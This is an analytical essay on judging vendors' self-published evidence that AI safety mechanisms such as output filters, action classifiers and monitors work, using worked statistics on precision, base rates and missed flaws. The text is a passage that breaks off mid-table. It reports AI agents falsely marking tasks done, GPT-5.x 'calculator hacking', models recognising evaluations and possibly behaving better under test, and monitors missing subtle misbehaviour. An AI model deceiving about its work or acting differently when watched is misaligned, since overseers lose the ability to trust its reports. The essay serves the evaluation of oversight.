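# Self-reported production demonstrations of AI safety architectures: what counts as evidence when the vendor runs the test

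## What is a production demonstration of a safety mechanism?

A production demonstration is a company's published account of a safety mechanism working on real tasks, including the flaws it caught, offered as evidence that the mechanism is effective. These mechanisms are components that companies often add to their AI systems to prevent harm or serious mistakes, such as a filter that blocks bad answers or a second AI model that checks the first one's work. Real users or employees supply the tasks, unlike in a laboratory test, and the company publishing the account usually also built the mechanism, ran it, and chose what to publish, unlike in an outside audit.

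*Production* here means live use of a system on real tasks, including when a company uses its own product for its own work. The *vendor* is the organisation that builds or sells the system and has an interest in the result. A *safety mechanism* is a component meant to detect or stop harmful or faulty behaviour, and a *safety architecture* is several such mechanisms working together.

A *governance claim* is the broader claim that an organisation's rules, reviews or controls over its AI systems operate and are effective. GenBrain AI, a start-up that runs its platform with AI agents (programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision), makes one in *Four Bugs, One Day* (2026). After its agents found and fixed four software bugs in a day, it concluded that "an agent organization can police itself." Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) similarly claim in *The CASE Framework*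 that every governance principle in their scheme corresponds to a mechanism they have run, in systems at "Fortune 50 scale". An outsider would need the records of the businesses concerned to check that. Evidence about a component (this filter blocked this answer) is often used to support a claim about a whole organisation, which is a large inference.

### The main mechanisms

An *output filter* checks a finished answer before the user sees it. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's question-answering assistant, decided to add one in July 2024 because red-team testers, who try to make a system misbehave, had found problems that the team did not think it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. The design record, *Output guardrails* (2024), describes a second model call that checks each generated answer and triggers an error message if the answer fails. The team noted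 that it did not yet know how often the filter would reject good answers in live use.

An *action classifier* does a similar job for an agent's actions. Before the agent runs a command, the classifier decides whether to allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier for the company's programming agent. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent prepares to delete branches on a remote server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

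A *monitor* checks a system's activity or reasoning and raises an alarm if it detects a problem, but it doesn't necessarily have to approve each step. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) describes a monitor that OpenAI uses to check GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deception in live use.

A *reviewing agent* reads another's work and comments on it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a product that sends a team of agents to look for bugs in each proposed change to a program, though only a person can approve the change.

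*Human approval* is the oldest of these mechanisms. Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or modified a file. On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, the default is now auto mode, in which the action classifier decides instead of the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In its earlier account of the classifier, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the requests and stopped paying close attention after enough of them. The 93% alone does not show that users were careless, since most of the requests may well be harmless.

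### A filter, 10,000 outputs and a blank cell

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A vendor runs an output filter on its chatbot. The filter processes 10,000 outputs and flags 300. Staff examine those 300 and find that 240 are faulty.

| | Faulty | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 (catches) | 60 (false alarms) | 300 |
| Not flagged | ? (misses) | ? | 9,700 |
| Total | ? | ? | 10,000 |

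A *catch* is a real flaw that the mechanism flagged or blocked, and a *miss* is a real flaw that it let through. A *false alarm* is a harmless item that it flagged. The vendor knows every count in the top row because staff reviewed what the filter flagged. It knows only the total of the row below because nobody read the other 9,700 outputs. The filter's log can't separate that total into misses and sound answers, because it records both the same way.

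Write *m* for the unknown number of misses. Four quantities describe the filter's performance, and only the first is free of *m*:

- *Precision*, the share of flagged items that are real flaws, is 240/300, or 80%.
- The *detection rate*, the share of real flaws that the filter caught, is 240/(240 + *m*). The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is one minus this.
- The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that the filter flagged, is 60/(9,760 − *m*).
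- The *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are faulty, is (240 + *m*)/10,000.

If *m* is 0, the filter caught every flaw and the base rate is 2.4%. If *m* is 240, it caught half of them. If *m* is 2,160, it caught one in ten, and almost a quarter of everything the chatbot wrote was faulty. The vendor's records fit all of these cases equally well. The false-positive rate only ranges from about 0.6% to about 0.8% across them, so a vendor that has checked its flags can have a good idea of how often the filter raises false alarms while knowing almost nothing about how many flaws it misses.

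Real base rates can be far lower than in this example. Before release, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, even without the model's additional safeguards. That is about five violations per 10,000 outputs.

### Five forms of report

What vendors publish about their mechanisms falls into five forms, and one document often mixes several.

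The simplest kind of demonstration is an account of one catch. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the part of the service that checks who is logging in. Code Review flagged the change as critical, and the engineer fixed it before it took effect, saying afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. In the invented example, this would be a description of one case selected from the 240.

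A count of catches reports all 240, or at least some number of them. GenBrain AI's count of four bugs in a day is a small example. Readers have to check that the vendor is counting catches, not flags. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a customer found an action the classifier had refused in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026, and calls this "evidence the classifier is doing real work". The figure shows that the classifier refuses actions but not how many of the refusals were right, so it corresponds to the 300 in the table.

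Some demonstrations report a rate, whose meaning depends on its denominator. Anthropic reports that Code Review produces findings on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines. These are shares of changes flagged. Anthropic also says its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. Readers could easily mistake this for a false-positive rate, but it concerns precision, the share of findings that are correct. It would mean a precision above 99% only if every unmarked finding were correct, and an engineer who ignores a wrong comment leaves it unmarked. None of these figures is a detection rate. Anthropic's account of auto mode does give an estimated miss rate and a false-positive rate, which is much more than most vendors offer.

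A demonstration goes further if it includes a *control*, a condition without the mechanism, or with some alternative to it, that shows what would have happened otherwise. Before Code Review, 16% of proposed changes at Anthropic got substantive review comments, and now 54% do. But this comparison counts comments, and a reader who cares about safety wants to know about bugs that reached users. Anthropic came closer to measuring that in the study behind its decision to make auto mode the default, which compared its classifier with human reviewers on dangerous commands that the researchers had inserted. A known flaw that testers insert on purpose is a *seeded fault*. Because the testers know how many they inserted, they can count the misses as well as the catches.

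Finally, an outside body may run the test. If the vendor pays for the work, sets its scope or controls its release, it is a *commissioned evaluation*. The term *independent evaluation* is for a test whose scope, method and publication the vendor does not control. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* belongs with the commissioned kind, since the results went into the document that OpenAI itself released with the model. (Apollo was testing the model's tendency to deceive, and not a mechanism for catching deception, but the arrangement is the same.)

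These forms have no strict ranking. A carefully measured rate can be stronger evidence than a comparison with a badly chosen control, and an outside tester with two days and no access to logs may learn less than the vendor's own staff.

### Why a vendor's evidence is worth having

Vendors' reports deserve attention even before somebody else has repeated the work, because they contain information that nobody else can supply. The best support for this comes from OpenAI, which has used live traffic to assess its models since at least 2025. For that year's GPT-5 system card, OpenAI measured factual errors on ChatGPT production traffic and found that 4.5% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5's reasoning version, against 12.7% for the older o3 model.

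A fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, followed in 2026. The researchers took real conversations with an existing model, removed its last answer and had a new, unreleased model write that answer instead. An AI grader labelled the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real traffic to check the forecasts. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It measures how often models misbehave and provides little evidence on how well a filter or monitor catches misbehaviour, but its reasons for using production data apply to both kinds of measurement.

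One reason is that the strongest evidence about behaviour in live use comes from private production data, which Williams and colleagues describe as "available only to AI developers". As a public substitute, they tried WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Outsiders can therefore learn something about how a model will behave, but assessing a safety mechanism is harder for them because usually only the vendor has the record of what a particular filter flagged.

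Real traffic also contains failures that no test designer thought of. GPT-5.1 developed a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which it used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated traffic would have caught this before release, though they call the evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour seen in hindsight. GPT-5.4 later provided stronger evidence that live use reveals what tests miss. Using a simulation built from real conversations, they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversation turns, but the rate in live use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks also revealed "novel failures" that existing tests had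 not captured. The company paused access and, before restoring some of it, added safeguards that included a monitor that follows an agent's whole sequence of steps.

The remaining reason is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to identify which came from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Most of the clues were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 mentioned evaluation less often when it wasn't asked. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), its written reasoning mentioned that it was under evaluation in 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

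Whether this awareness changes behaviour is less certain. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and said it could not rule out that the model behaves better in its tests than in deployment. But it found no consistent link between awareness and deception within individual test environments. I would therefore treat a model's good behaviour in a test with modest caution.

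A safety monitor tested on staged misbehaviour may face a different mix of cases in live use, so its detection rate in the test may not carry over.

Production evidence is weak on rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's shorter account of the same study, states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million, so staged tests remain necessary for such cases. "Production" can also mean only a selected part of production. The main study left out business customers, employees, programmers' direct access to the models and any conversation with a file attached.

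### The vendor's interest, and the demand for checkable claims

The access that makes a vendor's evidence valuable also gives the vendor control over it. The vendor picks the period, decides what counts as faulty, and can withhold results from a bad month. It also gains from a good result. Anthropic, for example, reports Code Review's performance on the same page where it offers the product for sale, at an average of $15 to $25 a review. The figures may still be accurate, and a company that relies on a mechanism for its own work has a reason to want it to function. But readers should ask which figures the vendor had and did not publish.

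OpenAI's two accounts of its forecasting study show how much can depend on the choice of figures, even when a company is unusually open. The shorter account focuses on the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the new method clearly beat the alternatives. In the full paper, Williams and colleagues also report a test across all 20 kinds, which they had committed to in advance. On that test, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Smaller vendors can be much more careless. In *2026 Year in Review*, GenBrain AI's founder, Beeri (2026), promises "real numbers" for the whole year, but the post, dated 11 December 2026, was already online in early October.

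Calls for outsiders to be able to check AI developers' statements predate these reports by several years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report by a large group from companies, universities and research institutes, noted that AI developers had adopted many ethical principles but that people outside a company had little means of telling whether it followed them. The report called for *verifiable claims*, which it defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. It drew a comparison with aviation, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity. Its ten recommendations included third-party auditing, as an alternative to self-assessment, and audit trails for safety-critical systems. OpenAI, where several of the co-authors worked, said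 at the time that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

Brundage and colleagues accepted that some important claims cannot be verified at all. An auditor with the logs could confirm or refute the invented vendor's statement that its filter flagged 300 outputs, of which 240 were faulty. The auditor could not yet do the same for a statement that the filter keeps users safe, because the vendor has not said how many misses would count against it.

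## What does one caught flaw prove?

One caught flaw proves that a mechanism can work and that flaws of that kind occur, but almost nothing about how often the mechanism works. GenBrain AI's *Four Bugs, One Day*, which describes its agents' work on 10 June 2026, is a good test case.

### The four bugs

On GenBrain AI's platform, when one agent assigns work to another, the system sends a message and stores a permanent record of the task. The software originally sent the message first, so if the second agent accepted within about a second, the record did not exist yet and the system dropped the acceptance without an error. Managing agents then received false warnings that nobody had taken the work. The agents reversed the order and added six tests. A test that accepted a task immediately after its assignment would have found the fault, which is of a kind that tests miss when they run each step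 separately.

The second bug was that fake tasks, used only to test the code, leaked into the live task list. An agent looking for its next job received one marked urgent, with a believable business reason, and flagged it instead of carrying it out because nobody had assigned it. This is the most interesting of the four bugs for safety because the agent declined an instruction of unknown origin. An ordinary check that a test run leaves the live task list unchanged would have found the leak, but it would not have shown how an agent responds to a fake task.

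The third bug affected dummy customer organisations that the company creates for testing. When someone asked the system to delete one, it returned the standard HTTP success code but deleted nothing. A routine test that creates an organisation, deletes it and then looks for it would have found this.

The fourth was an "organization-identity mismatch", which GenBrain AI says its agents spotted during routine processing before it could cause confusion. GenBrain AI doesn't say which identities failed to match or how the agents fixed the problem. It could have been the most serious bug of the day, if one customer's work was about to run under another customer's account, or as trivial as a wrong label in a log. Without those details, a reader also can't judge whether ordinary testing would have found it.

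For all four bugs, the company's own agents seem to have filled every other role. Beeri states in *How GenBrain AI Builds Itself* that agents produce every line of the platform and every blog post. If so, agents introduced the bugs, identified them as bugs, fixed them, confirmed the fixes and wrote the account. Beeri concludes, "We are our own proof." The bugs were also already in the live platform, so any tests and reviews before release had not stopped them.

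### Confirmation by another agent

GenBrain AI considers a fix complete only when the tests pass and someone other than its author, meaning another agent, has verified it. This review helped at least once, when an agent checking the repair for the leaked tasks found a separate faulty safeguard in the same area. Elena Kvochko, head of the AI company Trustguard AI, similarly told Fortune (2026) that one agent should write and another should edit, and that a separate AI system has to do the checking. GenBrain AI's agents run as separate sessions, but they are all sessions of Claude Code, so they may well share blind spots.

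The company's founder, Beeri, is more sceptical in *Verification-as-Code* than the company is in its blog post. He writes that agents "cannot reliably verify each other" because they all tend to declare a task done and move on. For two months, he tracked tasks that agents had marked as done. In 62% of cases the agent offered only a written assurance, and about 40% of those tasks were really done. In 28% it pointed to a specific code change, and about 75% were done. In the remaining 10% it had checked the live service, and about 95% were done. These figures put the overall share at about 55%. Beeri reports that this rose to 94% once the company required executable checks, small programs that test, for instance, whether a web page responds. He doesn't explain who established which tasks were really done.

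In another post with the same main title, Beeri describes how false reports spread. One agent reports that a service is running, a second relies on that report and marks its own task complete, and the agent acting as chief executive announces a finished feature while the service is crashing. His remedy is to have whoever assigns the work define what counts as done. But in the worked example from the earlier post, the agent making the repair writes the checks itself. A check written by the agent it tests is better than an unsupported claim, because an engineer can run it again, but it may test the wrong thing, which Beeri gives as one cause of the remaining 6% of failures.

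The lost acceptances have the best-documented fix of the four bugs, because anyone with the code could run the six tests. Readers have only the company's word about the identity mismatch.

GenBrain AI also reports that its agents correctly separated real problems from noise in 156 test failures that day. It doesn't say how many of the 156 were real, or who checked the sorting. An agent that dismissed a real failure as noise would have left the same record.

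### The likelihood ratio

Suppose that every detail of the four catches is true. How much should they raise a reader's opinion of the mechanism?

The *likelihood ratio* measures how well a piece of evidence separates two hypotheses. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Readers update by multiplying their earlier odds for the first hypothesis by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

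Suppose a good mechanism detects 80% of flaws and a poor one detects 10%. Each is exposed to 50 flaws, and catching one flaw does not affect the chance of catching the next. The good mechanism is almost certain to catch at least one, because its probability of missing all 50 is 0.2⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. The poor mechanism would miss all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it has about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one.

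The likelihood ratio is 1/0.995, or about 1.005. A reader who first thought the two mechanisms equally likely should move only from 50% to about 50.1% in favour of the good one after learning that the mechanism caught something.

More specific evidence can do far better:

| What the reader learns | Probability if the mechanism detects 80% | Probability if it detects 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
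| At least 1 catch among 50 flaws | almost 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| At least 4 catches among 50 flaws | almost 100% | 75% | 1.3 |
| At least 4 catches among 5 flaws | 74% | 0.05% | about 1,600 |
| Exactly 40 catches among 50 flaws | 14% | about 4 in 10³¹ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

The last ratio is too large to take literally, because the chance that a vendor miscounted is far greater than one in 10²⁹. But a reader who trusts the count of 40 out of 50 can rule out the poor mechanism.

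GenBrain AI's four catches could belong in the second row or the third, because the company doesn't say how many flaws there were in total. Catching four would be impressive if there were five and would hardly matter if there were 50. The catches also may not be independent, since GenBrain AI says three of the four bugs were really the same one, a failure that produced no error message. An agent good at spotting silent failures could catch all three and still be poor at finding anything else.

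### Choosing the day, the product and the story

The calculation so far doesn't account for the company's decision to publish the evidence. *Selective publication*, or publishing results because of how they turned out, weakens the evidence further, because even a poor mechanism will sometimes produce good results.

GenBrain AI's own figures suggest that a four-bug day could easily happen by chance. The company's *Three Months of Building in Public* (2026) reports 89 bugs fixed in 12 weeks, or about 1.06 a day. If fixes occurred at random at that rate, about 2.3% of days would have four or more, which is roughly two days in 12 weeks. The company would then have such a day to write about in most quarters, even if nothing unusual happened. This estimate is rough because it's unclear which 12 weeks the company counted, and because real fixes tend to cluster, which would make busy days even more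 common.

A company with several products can also choose among them. If it has ten safety mechanisms, each with a 10% chance of making an impressive catch in a given quarter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The company can write about that one and leave out the other nine.

A vendor also chooses which story to tell. GenBrain AI has published two about the same mechanism, a "human gate" that stops automatic prompts from reaching an agent for 15 minutes after a person has used that agent's terminal, so that the software doesn't interrupt a conversation. *How GenBrain AI Builds Itself* lists the gate among the mechanisms that keep the company from ever stalling, and someone who read only that post would count the gate as a success. But *How a 15-Minute Timeout Made Our Agent Fleet Permanently Idle* describes how the gate stopped every agent. The founder glanced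 at the terminals about every ten minutes, and each glance restarted the 15-minute clock, so the gate kept blocking prompts, including urgent wake-up calls. Separately, a misnamed password setting was breaking the messages between agents. Every automatic health check passed while the founder wondered why no agent was picking up new tasks.

To its credit, GenBrain AI published the failure, as well as *How Our AI Platform Gets Smarter After Every Outage*, which covers three serious incidents. In one of them, in June 2026, the same month as the four-bug day, the chief-executive agent restarted every two seconds and could do no work. But when GenBrain AI sets out its vision for customers, it refers them to the day the system caught its own bugs.

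A log that includes every case is much harder to shape in this way. In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a software project in which, from about two weeks in, he required his AI agent to record every mistake. The log reached 64 incidents. In 31 of them the agent had shipped work without checking it, and in 19 it had broken a rule it could correctly explain. The agent may have failed to log some mistakes, but nobody selected the 64 incidents to make a good story.

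### Public databases select the other way

In GenBrain AI's post, the organisation detected all four flaws itself. Such self-detection is much rarer in public records of AI failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480. An organisation's own monitoring detected the problem in only 24 of these, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

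The 5% figure doesn't show what share of their own flaws companies catch. When a company finds a flaw early and repairs it quietly, there is usually no public incident to record, and Mumtaz and colleagues say that the database probably under-represents such cases. Suppose companies catch 90% of their flaws. Internal detections would still make up 5% of the database if a caught flaw were about 1/170 as likely to be recorded as a missed one. If companies catch only 10%, a caught flaw would need to be about half as likely to be recorded. Neither ratio seems absurd, so the 5% is consistent with very different catch rates.

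Company posts mostly leave out failures that outsiders found, and public databases rarely include successes that insiders kept to themselves. Averaging 100% and 5% would not help, because nobody knows how much either source leaves out.

Vendors may also cite the same study's finding on monitoring, but part of that finding comes from the study's method. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly meeting this requirement, against 5.3% of the rest. Their automated coding counted how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so internally detected incidents were more likely to qualify. They also caution that organisations with internal monitoring may simply be better run.

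### When an incident account deserves more weight

Engineers could fairly object that people read incident reports to learn how things break, not to learn a detection rate. In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have for decades voluntarily reported dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). When Reynard, then its director, wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the system had received more than 297,000 reports in over nineteen years. He argues that accident investigators can generally establish what happened but have more trouble establishing why, which the people involved can often explain. He adds that a report that looks trivial alone can, together with others, point to a serious underlying problem.

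The FAA, the US aviation regulator, which funds the system, considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards but advises against using them to determine "distributions or trends". Many events go unreported, and NASA says in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports it collects. A vendor's account of a caught flaw can likewise help identify a hazard but can't establish how common such flaws are. An engineer elsewhere can read about GenBrain AI's lost acceptances and check whether their own software sends a message before it stores the record. That lesson is useful even if GenBrain AI exaggerated how its agents found the bug. The one-sentence account of the identity mismatch is too short to offer a similar lesson.

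Reynard also explains that pilots are candid because NASA keeps their names confidential and the FAA grants them limited immunity from penalties. When the FAA tried to run a similar programme in 1975, people in aviation were wary of confessing to the body that could punish them. A company that publishes under its own name has no such protection and wants to win customers, so its account is most believable when it reports things that could harm the company.

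Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is a good example. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. A company has little reason to invent a failure like this in a product it sells.

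Anthropic made the admission under some pressure, though. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that users had been complaining in large numbers for two months. That reduces the credit Anthropic deserves for candour, but it makes the account more credible, because outsiders could have contradicted a false one. InfoQ (2026) reports that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, published her own analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Detail also matters, because a vague admission gives outsiders little to check. Willison had earlier called OpenAI's first explanation of why ChatGPT had become excessively flattering "relatively thin", and welcomed the much fuller one that followed.

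An admission of failure can also serve as advertising. In its story of the idle agents, GenBrain AI complains that the field has "too many success stories", reports a fix for every fault it describes, and ends by inviting readers to try the platform and skip the company's mistakes. Anthropic's account also includes a favourable result. The company later ran its Code Review product on the faulty changes. The newer Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single catch, in a test that Anthropic set up after it knew what the bug was.

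Even a wholly credible admission of one missed flaw is weak evidence about the detection rate. A mechanism that detects 80% of flaws will almost certainly miss at least one out of 50 flaws, and so will one that detects 10%. Anthropic's account is strong evidence that this bug got past its automated review, but it doesn't show whether that review usually catches most bugs or very few.

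## What do counts of catches leave out?

A count of catches leaves out how many items the mechanism checked, how many harmless ones it flagged and how many real flaws it missed. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether a large count came from an excellent mechanism or a poor one. In a typical example, an engineer's blog post, *AI Safety Is Not a Checkbox*, reports that a safety system for business applications that run on language models "has caught over 14,000 problematic outputs in production".

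### Fourteen thousand problematic outputs

The system screens requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. In one case, a badly cleaned database field put a customer's home address into the model's input, the model repeated the address in its answer, and the output checks blocked it. The total of 14,000 is harder to interpret than that single case, because the post supplies little of what a reader needs:

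| What a reader needs | What the post provides |
|---|---|
| Total outputs | No figure |
| False alarms | About 3% of harmless requests, for the classifier that sorts incoming requests; no figure for the output checks |
| Misses | No count, though the engineer says that subtle fabrications, such as a slightly wrong date, get through |
| Severity | Three incidents in which the system prevented exposure of personal data; no breakdown of the rest |
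| Period | "Past 18 months" in one place, "last year" in another |

The most important omission is the total number of outputs. If the applications produced a million, the system blocked 1.4% of them and the underlying model has a serious problem, but if they produced 100 million, it blocked about 0.014%.

False alarms could also account for much of the count. Suppose the output checks wrongly flagged 3% of harmless outputs, the same rate as the classifier for incoming requests. About 467,000 harmless outputs would then be enough to produce 14,000 flags. Nothing in the post suggests this happened, and staff may have confirmed all 14,000, but the post doesn't report that they did.

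The severity of the problems caught is unclear because the output checks cover issues including toxic language, leaked personal data, invented citations and wrong formatting. A badly formatted table and a leaked home address might each count as one problematic output.

A rising count is also hard to interpret. The engineer's team watches how often the checks trigger, and according to the post, a sudden spike could come from a new kind of attack, a change in what users ask or a fault in the classifiers. A year's total is ambiguous in the same way, because it grows when the filter improves, the model gets worse, traffic increases or somebody makes the filter stricter.

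The engineer acknowledges that the team built the safety checks first and only then "scrambled to measure whether they were working", and would now start with the measurement.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

Even if the engineer had published the detection rate and false-positive rate of the output checks, a reader would also need the base rate of flaws to tell what share of the 14,000 catches were real flaws.

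Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, and suppose the filter sees *N* items. Of these, *bN* are faulty, and the filter flags *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and the filter flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the catches by all the flags cancels *N* and leaves:

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Take a filter that detects 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Over a million items, it would produce these results:

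| Base rate | Faulty items | Catches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The filter is the same in every row, but about half of its flags are right when one item in 100 is faulty, and fewer than one in 100 are right when one item in 10,000 is faulty. Between the last two rows, the number of real flaws falls tenfold, while the total number of flags falls only from 10,890 to 10,089. So a vendor that counts flags could report almost the same figure for a model that rarely fails and for one that fails ten times as often.

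Vendors often test filters on sets with a large share of faulty examples, because a realistic mix would contain too few flaws to learn from. If half the examples are faulty, this filter has a precision of 99%. That figure is correct for the test but does not predict precision in live use, where flaws are rarer. The detection rate and the false-positive rate carry over better, if the flaws and the harmless items in the test resemble the real ones.

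A filter with low precision can still be useful. If a missed flaw could expose customers' medical records, a company may be willing to have staff read 100 flags to find one real flaw. High precision can also hide a weakness, because a filter that flags only blatant cases will usually be right when it flags something but will miss the subtler ones.

### Checking what the filter let through

*Verification bias* arises when people check mainly the items that a test has flagged and then estimate the test's accuracy from those items. In the invented example, staff read the 300 flagged outputs and found 240 faulty ones. If the vendor calculates a detection rate from those, it gets 240 out of 240, or 100%. It would get 100% no matter how many flaws the filter missed, because the calculation includes only flagged outputs.

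Complaints from users can make the bias harder to notice. Suppose the filter catches 240 faulty answers and users report ten more that it let through. The vendor now has some evidence of misses and calculates a detection rate of 240/250, or 96%. But most people who receive a faulty answer don't report it, and many can't tell that it is faulty, for example when the summary of a contract gives a plausible but wrong date.

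The vendor can avoid this by reading a random sample of what the filter let through. Suppose staff read 500 of the 9,700 unflagged outputs and find that 5 are faulty. That is 1% of the sample, and 1% of 9,700 is 97. The vendor can now fill in the blank row:

| | Faulty | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not flagged | about 97 | about 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | about 337 | about 9,663 | 10,000 |

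The estimated detection rate is 240/337, or about 71%. The vendor that relied on complaints would have claimed 96%.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only five faulty outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty outputs runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or about 32 to 225 misses, so the detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 52% to 88%. If staff read 2,000 outputs and found 20 faulty, the estimate would stay at 71% but the interval would shrink to about 62% to 80%. A vendor should publish the interval along with the estimate, because users need different precautions for a filter that misses half of all flaws than for one that misses an eighth.

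Readers also make mistakes, which matter more when flaws are rare. If a reader wrongly marks one in 100 sound answers as faulty, a sample of 500 sound answers will contain about five apparent flaws. The vendor found five, so the reader's errors could account for the entire estimate of 97 misses. A second person should check those five before anyone extrapolates from them, and should also recheck some of the 495 answers the reader passed, since the reader can miss real flaws too.

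Researchers who build monitors have the same problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *MALT* (2025) that monitors had helped to detect misbehaviour by AI agents, but that a lack of public, labelled examples limited how well it could measure its own monitors' accuracy. METR therefore released 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Because every transcript is labelled, a tester can count what a monitor misses. The dataset can't supply the base rate in another company's live use, which has to come from that company's own traffic.

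### OpenAI's thousand alerts

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, from March 2026, includes more of the missing numbers than the engineer's post. The monitor reads the work of programming agents used by OpenAI's staff. It had checked tens of millions of *trajectories*, the complete records of an agent's steps on a task. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them prompted by deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported on their own.

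OpenAI gives an approximate total, so readers can estimate the alert rate, which they couldn't do for the 14,000. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts on at least ten million trajectories, or at most about one per 10,000. Even if every moderate alert were false, the false-positive rate at that level would be about 0.01%. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless trajectories would have raised 100,000 or more false alarms.

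The alerts are much weaker evidence about misses. Suppose there were 20 million trajectories and 500 of the alerts were real catches. If the monitor missed a real problem in one trajectory per 100,000, there would be 200 misses and a detection rate of 71%. If it missed one in every 10,000, there would be the same number of alerts but 2,000 misses and a detection rate of 20%.

Random sampling, which worked for the invented filter, helps little here. Even with one miss per 10,000 trajectories, a random sample of 500 would have about a 95% chance of containing none. Reviewers would need to read tens of thousands of long transcripts to find a handful of misses. They could instead concentrate on riskier kinds of work, test the monitor with seeded faults, or compare its detections with those from a second source.

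Employees' reports are such a second source. Biologists use *capture–recapture* to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably took about 30% of all the fish. Similarly, if the monitor finds *n*₁ real incidents, employees report *n*₂, and *k* appear in both groups, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*k*, and the monitor's estimated detection rate is *k*/*n*₂.

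For OpenAI's monitor, *k* equals *n*₂, since it flagged everything that employees reported. The estimated detection rate is 100%.

But the estimate assumes that the incidents employees notice are no easier for the monitor to detect than the ones they overlook. In practice, some incidents are obvious to everyone. Deleting a colleague's files is likely to attract attention from both a person and a monitor, while a slightly misleading summary may escape both. Suppose there are 1,000 real incidents:

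| | Real incidents | Flagged by the monitor | Reported by employees | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Subtle | 800 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 40 | 40 |

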